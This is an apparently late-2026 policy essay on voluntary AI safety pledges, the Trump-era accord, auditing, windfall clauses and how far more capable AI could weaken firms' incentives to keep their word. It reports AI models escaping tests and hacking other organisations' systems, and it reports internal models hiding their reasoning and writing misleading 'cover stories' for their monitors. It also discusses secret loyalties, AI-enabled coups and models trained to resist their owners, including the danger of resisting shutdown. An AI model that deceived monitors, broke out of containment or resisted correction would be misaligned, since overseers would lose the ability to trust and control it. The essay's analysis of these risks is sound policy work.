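Some of these promises require little of a company. One that sells AI to cancer researchers keeps the last promise through its ordinary business. The promise to test is more demanding because testing can delay a release.

The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they didn't cover any models from a company that never surpassed GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. All the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Congress passed no such law, and President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

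### What came of the 2023 promises

The companies' record after a year was patchy, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, said that most were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For instance, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but not jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment on reporting flaws was so vague that even such schemes arguably complied.

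Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive assessment. They took 30 indicators from the wording of the commitments and applied them to all 16 companies. For each indicator, a company scored one point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with four points (13 percent).

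Companies did worst on protecting model weights, scoring an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned only about half of the points available to them on the three indicators.

A zero for protecting model weights is less worrying for some companies than for others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some signatories largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The pledge covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, so it did not apply to the Llama models that Meta lets anyone download. Companies may also have security reasons for not describing their defences.

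The study counts undisclosed practices as failures, so a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so gets no credit. The method can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. OpenAI, the top scorer, had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper. Under the study's rules, that report could not lower OpenAI's score.

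The scores therefore measure how much companies have shown the public. This matters because the companies made these promises to earn trust, and people have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check. But the scores don't measure whether the promises changed anything, because a company may have earned points for things it was already doing in 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of future pledges publish a report after six months, explaining what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

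The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, had the highest scores, all at least 60 percent. This fits Lenox's argument that the largest firms support a shared scheme because they would lose most if it failed. However, two of the four indicators on sharing information concern a forum or similar mechanism, so membership itself may have raised their scores. Large companies also tend to publish more in general, which may have had the same effect.

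### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that a fixed date and a visible product can get companies to act, at least when they have promised to publish a document.

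xAI met the deadline only with its draft of placeholders. Several other signatories, including France's Mistral, had published nothing by the deadline.

In Seoul, the companies also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause and the similar changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are hard to reconcile with this commitment. However, a company that sets its own thresholds can argue that it has never crossed one, and the governments that received the promise had no agreed way to dispute that or to penalise a company that withdrew.

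### September 2026

By September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, AI company heads Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a plan that Amodei published. Under one proposal, AI companies would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei said Anthropic was committing to this whether or not others did. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

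Such access could make breaches much easier to detect. For example, an evaluator with a company laptop might have been able to check how much computing power OpenAI's safety team received. But a company that grants access voluntarily can restrict or end it, and it is unclear whether any evaluator has received such access yet.

Any of the companies could have slowed down alone, but their proposals relied on rivals and, to some extent, governments joining in. Amodei wanted the leading developers to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from the US and other democratic governments. Cigarette makers had needed Congress's help to stop advertising on television together because of antitrust law. Altman said his company didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before working on safety.

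Amodei also ranked possible agreements with countries such as China by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

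### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Two weeks later, on 29 September 2026, six companies signed an agreement with President Trump that did not limit the speed of development. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The document is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump published it that evening as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI.

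Zuckerberg was the main author of the Trump AI accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the companies met Trump for lunch, and Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", a fair description given that nobody can enforce it. He also said that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

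The agreement has four points, which *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) sets out in detail. The agreement originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates from a White House statement.

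| What each company promised in September | What it agreed to do by a set date |
|---|---|
| Controls to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, covering dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons | Announce a timetable by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
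| An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to oversee the whole system | Aim to hold a meeting that reviews compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four points into law over time.

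Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. For example, all the signatories except xAI had promised outside testing in 2023. The new element is an auditor who examines the company's controls as well as its models, and who reports to directors instead of to the managers responsible for the next release.

That helps only if the directors and managers act on what they hear. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into Hugging Face.

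### Who stayed out, and why the others signed

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Both companies had signed in 2023 and were among the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study, so their absence can't simply be put down to careless companies avoiding scrutiny. xAI, which had a much weaker safety record, did sign, but one signature is poor evidence of adverse selection.

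The companies that signed faced little danger of a federal law. Earlier the same day, Trump had said he would "never stifle" the technology, and Duball reports that he continued to oppose federal legislation while Congress was deadlocked. The agreement therefore resembles the government-sponsored programmes Lyon described, which tend to appear when there is hardly any threat of law.

But the companies had other reasons to worry. Their models had recently escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Voters in both parties opposed new data centres, and Trump said the companies had agreed to help win people over by supporting schools or cutting energy costs. OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A public agreement on safety might reassure neighbours, customers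 and investors even if Congress was doing nothing.

The political threat has grown since then. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Bill Gates has urged it to create an AI regulator immediately. The companies' last deadlines fall in the same month. Nobody has shown that the companies or the White House chose the dates because of the change in Congress. But companies that can point to newly hired auditors will have a better argument for being left to regulate themselves, as cigarette makers did in 1965 when they could point to their new code.

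### What has happened so far

The companies and the White House have mostly set up the arrangements for carrying out the agreement. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic over military use. When Stan reported on the timetable on 6 December, the first deadlines were still more than three weeks away, so no company could yet have missed one.

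The deadlines are not demanding. A company can meet the 31 December deadline just by hiring an auditor, because there is no date for completing the auditor's work. The companies promised only to "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but says it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed them.

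The agreement was not designed to slow releases, and there is little sign that it did. Companies kept releasing new models in October and November. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, so the agreement cannot have been the reason. That week Altman said pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Anthropic presented the training delay it announced in November as its own decision. These delays show that leading companies will sometimes slow down for a few weeks, but the coordinated slowdown their leaders had called for in September had not begun.

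### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies signed ten AI principles in Britain. King Charles had invited companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on British-American relations, drafted the text. The signatories promise to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Other principles concern fairness, human dignity and the environment.

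LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Their wording resembles the broad aims that Börkey and Lévêque found in most industry codes, and a breach of a promise to be prudent would be hard to prove. Microsoft signed the principles, though it had declined to sign the American agreement two months earlier. That agreement asked for an auditor and a board committee, and the absence of either is much easier to notice than a lack of prudence. Microsoft had also retreated from the EU disinformation code before the code's audits began, but in both cases it may have had reasons unrelated to these checks.

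### For and against the voluntary approach

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves questions about governing AI unanswered. The best argument for this view is that the companies moved quickly. The American version of Responsible Care took 16 years to require independent certification, whereas the AI companies agreed at signing to hire outside auditors within about three months. Congress had produced nothing comparable in the three years since the first White House commitments.

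A voluntary scheme can also test rules before a legislature makes them law. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the first commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible laws in action. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies test different methods and use the same one across countries with different legal systems. Such testing is useful because nobody yet knows how to audit a company's control over its models. Trump made a cruder version of the argument when he said that the models were too complex for outsiders to get into, though this is hard to reconcile with an agreement to hire outside auditors.

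In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the FCC, objects that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. This seems to be the agreement's main weakness. The auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. A company might, for example, have a rule to review a model's suspicious actions within a month. An auditor could confirm that the company always follows this rule, but a month would be far too slow to stop a model that was breaking into another company's computers. The outside reviews of Responsible Care in the 1990s had the same flaw.

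The four points also do not require a company to publish its auditor's findings, the same fault that Wang and colleagues identified in the 2023 commitments. This makes Trump's prediction about enforcement doubtful. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as saying of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." To do that, they would need to know what their rivals' auditors had found and be able to penalise a breach, and the agreement provides for neither.

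Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center goes further than Wheeler, telling reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies could reduce the danger. Changing the race is the hardest of these to achieve through voluntary pledges. Each company promised to look after its own models, so a signatory that delays a release because of its auditor's concerns has no assurance that the others will wait.

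Londoño and Wheeler disagree less than their titles suggest, because even a supporter of self-regulation can want auditors to use a common standard and report publicly. The companies are due to announce their timetables for internal controls by 31 December. If each company writes its own standards and keeps its auditor's findings private, Wheeler's criticism will be right even if every company meets its deadlines.

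## How far more capable AI could change a firm's reasons to keep its word

The companies that signed the September agreement have close competitors, need customers and staff, and face a new Congress in January. Suppose instead that one company had AI far more capable than anyone else's, and that this AI did whatever its owners ordered. No company is in that position yet. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, but the two compete closely and have struggled to control those models.

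The prospect of a new law would still matter to a company far ahead of its competitors. Legislators can restrict a technology they don't understand, and such a large lead would probably attract more of their attention. But they would struggle to enforce a law if they did not know what AI the company had, and a government that relied on that AI might not want to try. Customers would have even less influence, because leaving would mean settling for much worse AI, and the company might earn more by using its best models itself than by selling access to them.

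Investors have seldom supported restraint. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024, according to Model Republic, that AI companies' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Training runs cost billions of dollars, and in their view the investors and computing suppliers who pay for these runs will not tolerate promises that reduce returns, so even a company founded to pursue safety has to behave like one that maximises profit. Former employees and board members of AI companies gave a US Senate committee a similar warning, according to the news service MLex. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it risked billions of dollars by refusing the Pentagon's terms and kept its investors. A company rich enough to do without new investment would escape this pressure, and its conduct would depend more on what its owners wanted.

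Rivals would also matter less. They could no longer win over customers who felt betrayed, so the company would have less reason to keep its promises, but it also couldn't cite competition as a reason to drop them. Under Anthropic's current policy, for example, its promise to wait still applies when no competitor is close.

### A prize that ends the game

The repeated-game condition assumes that a firm that cheats gains only for a while, after which others in the market can punish it. With AI, one breach might win a lead that nobody can reverse, because a company can use each model to help build a better one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that AI companies will earn much more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling more of today's AI.

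A permanent prize changes the arithmetic even when detection is certain. In the earlier example, a firm earned 10 a year by keeping its promise, 16 in the year it broke it and 6 a year once caught, and a dollar next year was worth 80 cents today. Keeping the promise was worth 50 and breaking it was worth 40. Now suppose there is a chance w that the breach puts the firm beyond punishment and lets it earn 30 a year from the next year onwards. In today's money that income is worth 120, compared with 24 for the income of a firm that is caught and punished. Breaking the promise is therefore worth

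16 + 120w + 24(1 − w) = 40 + 96w,

which is more than 50 once w exceeds about 10 percent. Patience usually helps a firm keep its word, but a patient firm also puts a high value on a permanent prize. If w is above one in six, this firm breaks its promise however patient it is.

Nobody knows whether any lead in AI would be permanent. OpenAI's early lead did not last, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as now "beating OpenAI at its own game". But managers act on the odds they believe in, and Karpf notes that Anthropic has been talking about a potential $30 trillion market.

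A large lead could also make restraint easier. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race between companies to build AI powerful enough to change society irreversibly. Each company chooses a safety level s between zero and one, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much a company minds losing, and e = 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster.

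The leader can add precautions until the runner-up would rather overtake it by being reckless. If the leader is ahead in capability by Δ, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, and that is also what it can expect to earn by winning. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

s = Δ / e.

With e at 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If its lead doubles to 0.8, it can choose complete safety.

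This result is encouraging about accidents, because in the model a disaster ruins the winner along with everyone else. It does not apply to a promise such as Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance, which the company could benefit from breaking while harming only other people. The lead also has to last long enough, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China.

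### No fear of punishment

If a company will earn as much after a breach as before it, the repeated-game condition gives it no reason to comply. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the extreme case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials. AI that could do their work would remove that need. They warn about AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties that developers could build into systems other people use, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities. The possible plotters they consider include leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officers.

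The report describes a possibility that depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace all those people. But a company could escape punishment without overthrowing anyone if it became too useful to penalise. American agencies reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was still trying to shut the company out. Anthropic was keeping a promise in that dispute, but the same usefulness could protect a company that broke one.

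A company with extraordinary AI would still need chips, electricity and buildings, all of which are under some government's authority. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the companies that rent out computing power as intermediaries in regulating AI, since they can help check whether a customer complies and cut it off if it doesn't. An AI company could not quickly replace such a supplier, however capable its models were.

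Hermle and Leicht's argument exposes a weakness in this reply. If computing suppliers want a return on their money, they are more likely to abandon a company for pausing than for breaking a promise to pause. Their power would therefore support a pledge only if a government told them how to use it. Google also designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so a regulator could not put pressure on it through a supplier of rented computing. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic showed that a government can threaten a leading AI company with large losses, but in that case the government used its power against restraint.

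### Replacing the people who could object

Much of what outsiders know about broken AI promises came from staff. Former OpenAI employees revealed that its safety team was short of computing power. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills about unreleased models. Some employees fear that executives will put profit before safety. Staff can also organise openly. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

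Employees who might talk make a breach more likely to be detected, and those who might refuse make it harder to carry out. Obedient AI would neither talk nor refuse. Anthropic's AI research threshold already covers AI that could do its researchers' jobs. A company would probably replace its staff gradually, and it could keep the people least likely to object. Well before then, other employees may stay quiet because of money. According to MLex, witnesses told the senators that record valuations could make it harder for employees to speak up.

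However, staff have not reliably supported keeping pledges. OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman when the non-profit's board dismissed him in 2023, and some of Anthropic's staff defended the end of its promise to pause. Replacing staff with AI would remove people who might defend a breach as well as people who might expose it. But a company that wanted to break its word would still be safer without them, because a single employee could expose the breach by telling a journalist.

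### Models that never leave the company

Customers and researchers cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment, argues that companies may have strong reasons to permanently keep their most advanced systems for internal use, especially to automate AI research. Such systems might have fewer safeguards than public ones, and outsiders would understand them less well.

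Mills found that Anthropic and OpenAI were already debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models. Patel explains why a leading company might. Preparing a model for the public slows the company's research, because it requires safeguards, legal work and training for uses that don't help build better AI, such as designing presentations. A powerful release might also provoke a government reaction that secret use would not. But the company would give up revenue, so it would keep its best models private for long only if it expected much more from its internal research.

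*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that the law offers limited help. A company may be able to describe a working internal system as research, which some rules exempt. Regulators also cannot find out on their own what systems a company has internally, so they need information that only oversight could force it to disclose. Toh argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

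AI might make such oversight cheaper. It could read every log and message from thousands of AI agents, which no team of human inspectors could do. The monitoring that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face hack is expensive but affordable for a company of its size. But Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for their monitors. Cheaper monitoring also makes a broken promise easier for outsiders to detect only if someone independent of the company can run the monitoring or see the results.

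### The Windfall Clause

Several remedies try to change a firm's calculation before it becomes too powerful to punish. They work on different parts of it.

| Remedy | What it changes for the firm | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Makes the prize for winning smaller | A court that can make the winner pay |
| Promise conditional on rivals | Makes restraint less costly | Knowing what rivals are doing |
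| Outside audit | Makes detection more likely | Demanding standards and a real penalty |
| AI that refuses certain orders | Makes a breach harder to carry out | Owners being unable to remove the refusals unnoticed |

The Windfall Clause is a contract to give away part of any extraordinary profit from AI. Companies would choose whether to sign it, but a court could enforce it afterwards. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets the indicative trigger at annual profits of 1 percent of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever earned that much, and Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of gross world product.

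In one illustration, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It pays at rates that rise in steps, as with income tax.

| Part of the year's profit | Share of world output | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2.412 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Remaining $2.32 trillion | Above 1% | 20% | $464 billion |
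| Total: $5 trillion | About 1.9% | | $488.12 billion |

A company would pay 50 percent of any profit above 10 percent of world output. The small payments below the main trigger are meant to make it harder for the company to argue later that it never intended the contract to be binding.

The main attraction of a windfall pledge is that a company can sign it while a windfall still seems remote. At that stage the company expects to give up little, and signing immediately improves its standing with staff and the public. Once it sees a real prospect of such profits, it has much more reason to refuse. OpenAI accepted its profit cap at a similarly early stage. Anthropic's talk of a $30 trillion market suggests that this early period may be ending.

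A clause at these rates would weaken the temptation to breach only slightly. If it took a tenth of the permanent prize in the earlier example, leaving 27 a year instead of 30, the chance of winning needed to make a breach worthwhile would rise from about 10 percent to 12. Bova and colleagues' model gives a similar result. Suppose companies rate seeing the money go to good causes at only 0.2, on the scale where a rival's victory counts as 0.8. A pledge of half the prize then raises the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.9, because the runner-up has less to gain by overtaking. A pledge of a tenth raises it only to 0.54.

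The main objection is that the winner might not pay. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, considers a company that breaks the contract before the windfall arrives, perhaps by selling its technology. Courts do not compensate for losses that are only "remote speculation", and a judge might well view a claim on 1 percent of the world economy that way. A court also would not undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit under the clause, but an early sale might fetch too little to trigger a large payment.

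Even after the windfall, the company could refuse to pay and risk a lawsuit. If it owed $488 billion and had a 30 percent chance of losing in court, refusing would have an expected cost of about $146 billion plus legal fees. The law student suggests promising shares instead of cash, since English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company this powerful might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the charity that receives the money access to any AI that would help the company in court, but this would also depend on the company keeping its promise.

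### Promises that depend on rivals

Bova and colleagues' version of the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company has to fear that signing will put it at a disadvantage. In the model, companies rarely want to withdraw, even after they learn who is ahead. They also have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous.

But if one company refuses to sign, none of the others are bound. The condition also doesn't restrain a company so far ahead that its rivals' conduct no longer affects it. And when companies keep their best models secret, it is hard to tell whether the condition has been met.

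Lifland proposes a different default, in which the United States would pause AI research at once and try to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. The obvious risk is that China could use the negotiations to catch up. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### Auditors and the public

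The signatories of the September agreement are due to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Amodei's proposals for legislation go further. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, along with the employee-like access for evaluators that Anthropic had already promised in September. Evaluators inside the company could partly replace staff as witnesses, provided the company could not send them away.

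Model Republic mainly objects that auditing achieves little if the standards are weak. An auditor would probably confirm that Anthropic followed its legal compliance framework, because the framework is easy to pass. Model Republic points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for a government to choose the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Detection also needs to be backed by a penalty, and California's maximum fine is tiny next to the $730 billion at which investors valued OpenAI when Model Republic made the comparison.

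Amodei has suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. Patel would require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days first. This would prevent a company from secretly using one generation of models to build the next, and would give millions of users a chance to find faults.

Some of the people Mills interviewed think the best models are already too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that cannot trust a model with the public should not trust it to build the next one. His argument is stronger for a model that deceives its own developers than for one that behaves properly with staff but that a determined stranger could trick into helping with a weapon. A rule requiring companies to release the second kind of model, in order to reveal its dangers, could give that stranger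 the chance to use it.

### AI that refuses its owners

If AI takes over employees' work, it could also take over their role in refusing improper orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers set rules against their AI helping with coups and train it to follow those rules. They also recommend checking the AI for secret loyalties. With these safeguards, a company's leaders might not be able to count on obedience, even if they had dismissed most of their human employees.

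The main difficulty is that the owners control the training. A company can make a version without the refusals, much as Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with a version of Claude that had fewer restrictions. Outsiders would need to inspect every powerful model inside the company, including any it had not disclosed. Even then, a model that can mislead its monitors might pass.

Refusal also has a downside when the AI is wrong. Developers need to be able to correct or shut down a model that misbehaves, and a model trained to resist its owners might resist that too. This is a good reason to keep the list of orders it refuses short and never to include shutdown. But unless someone outside the company can check the training, a promise to build in such refusals is itself a voluntary pledge, which the owners can break by retraining the model.
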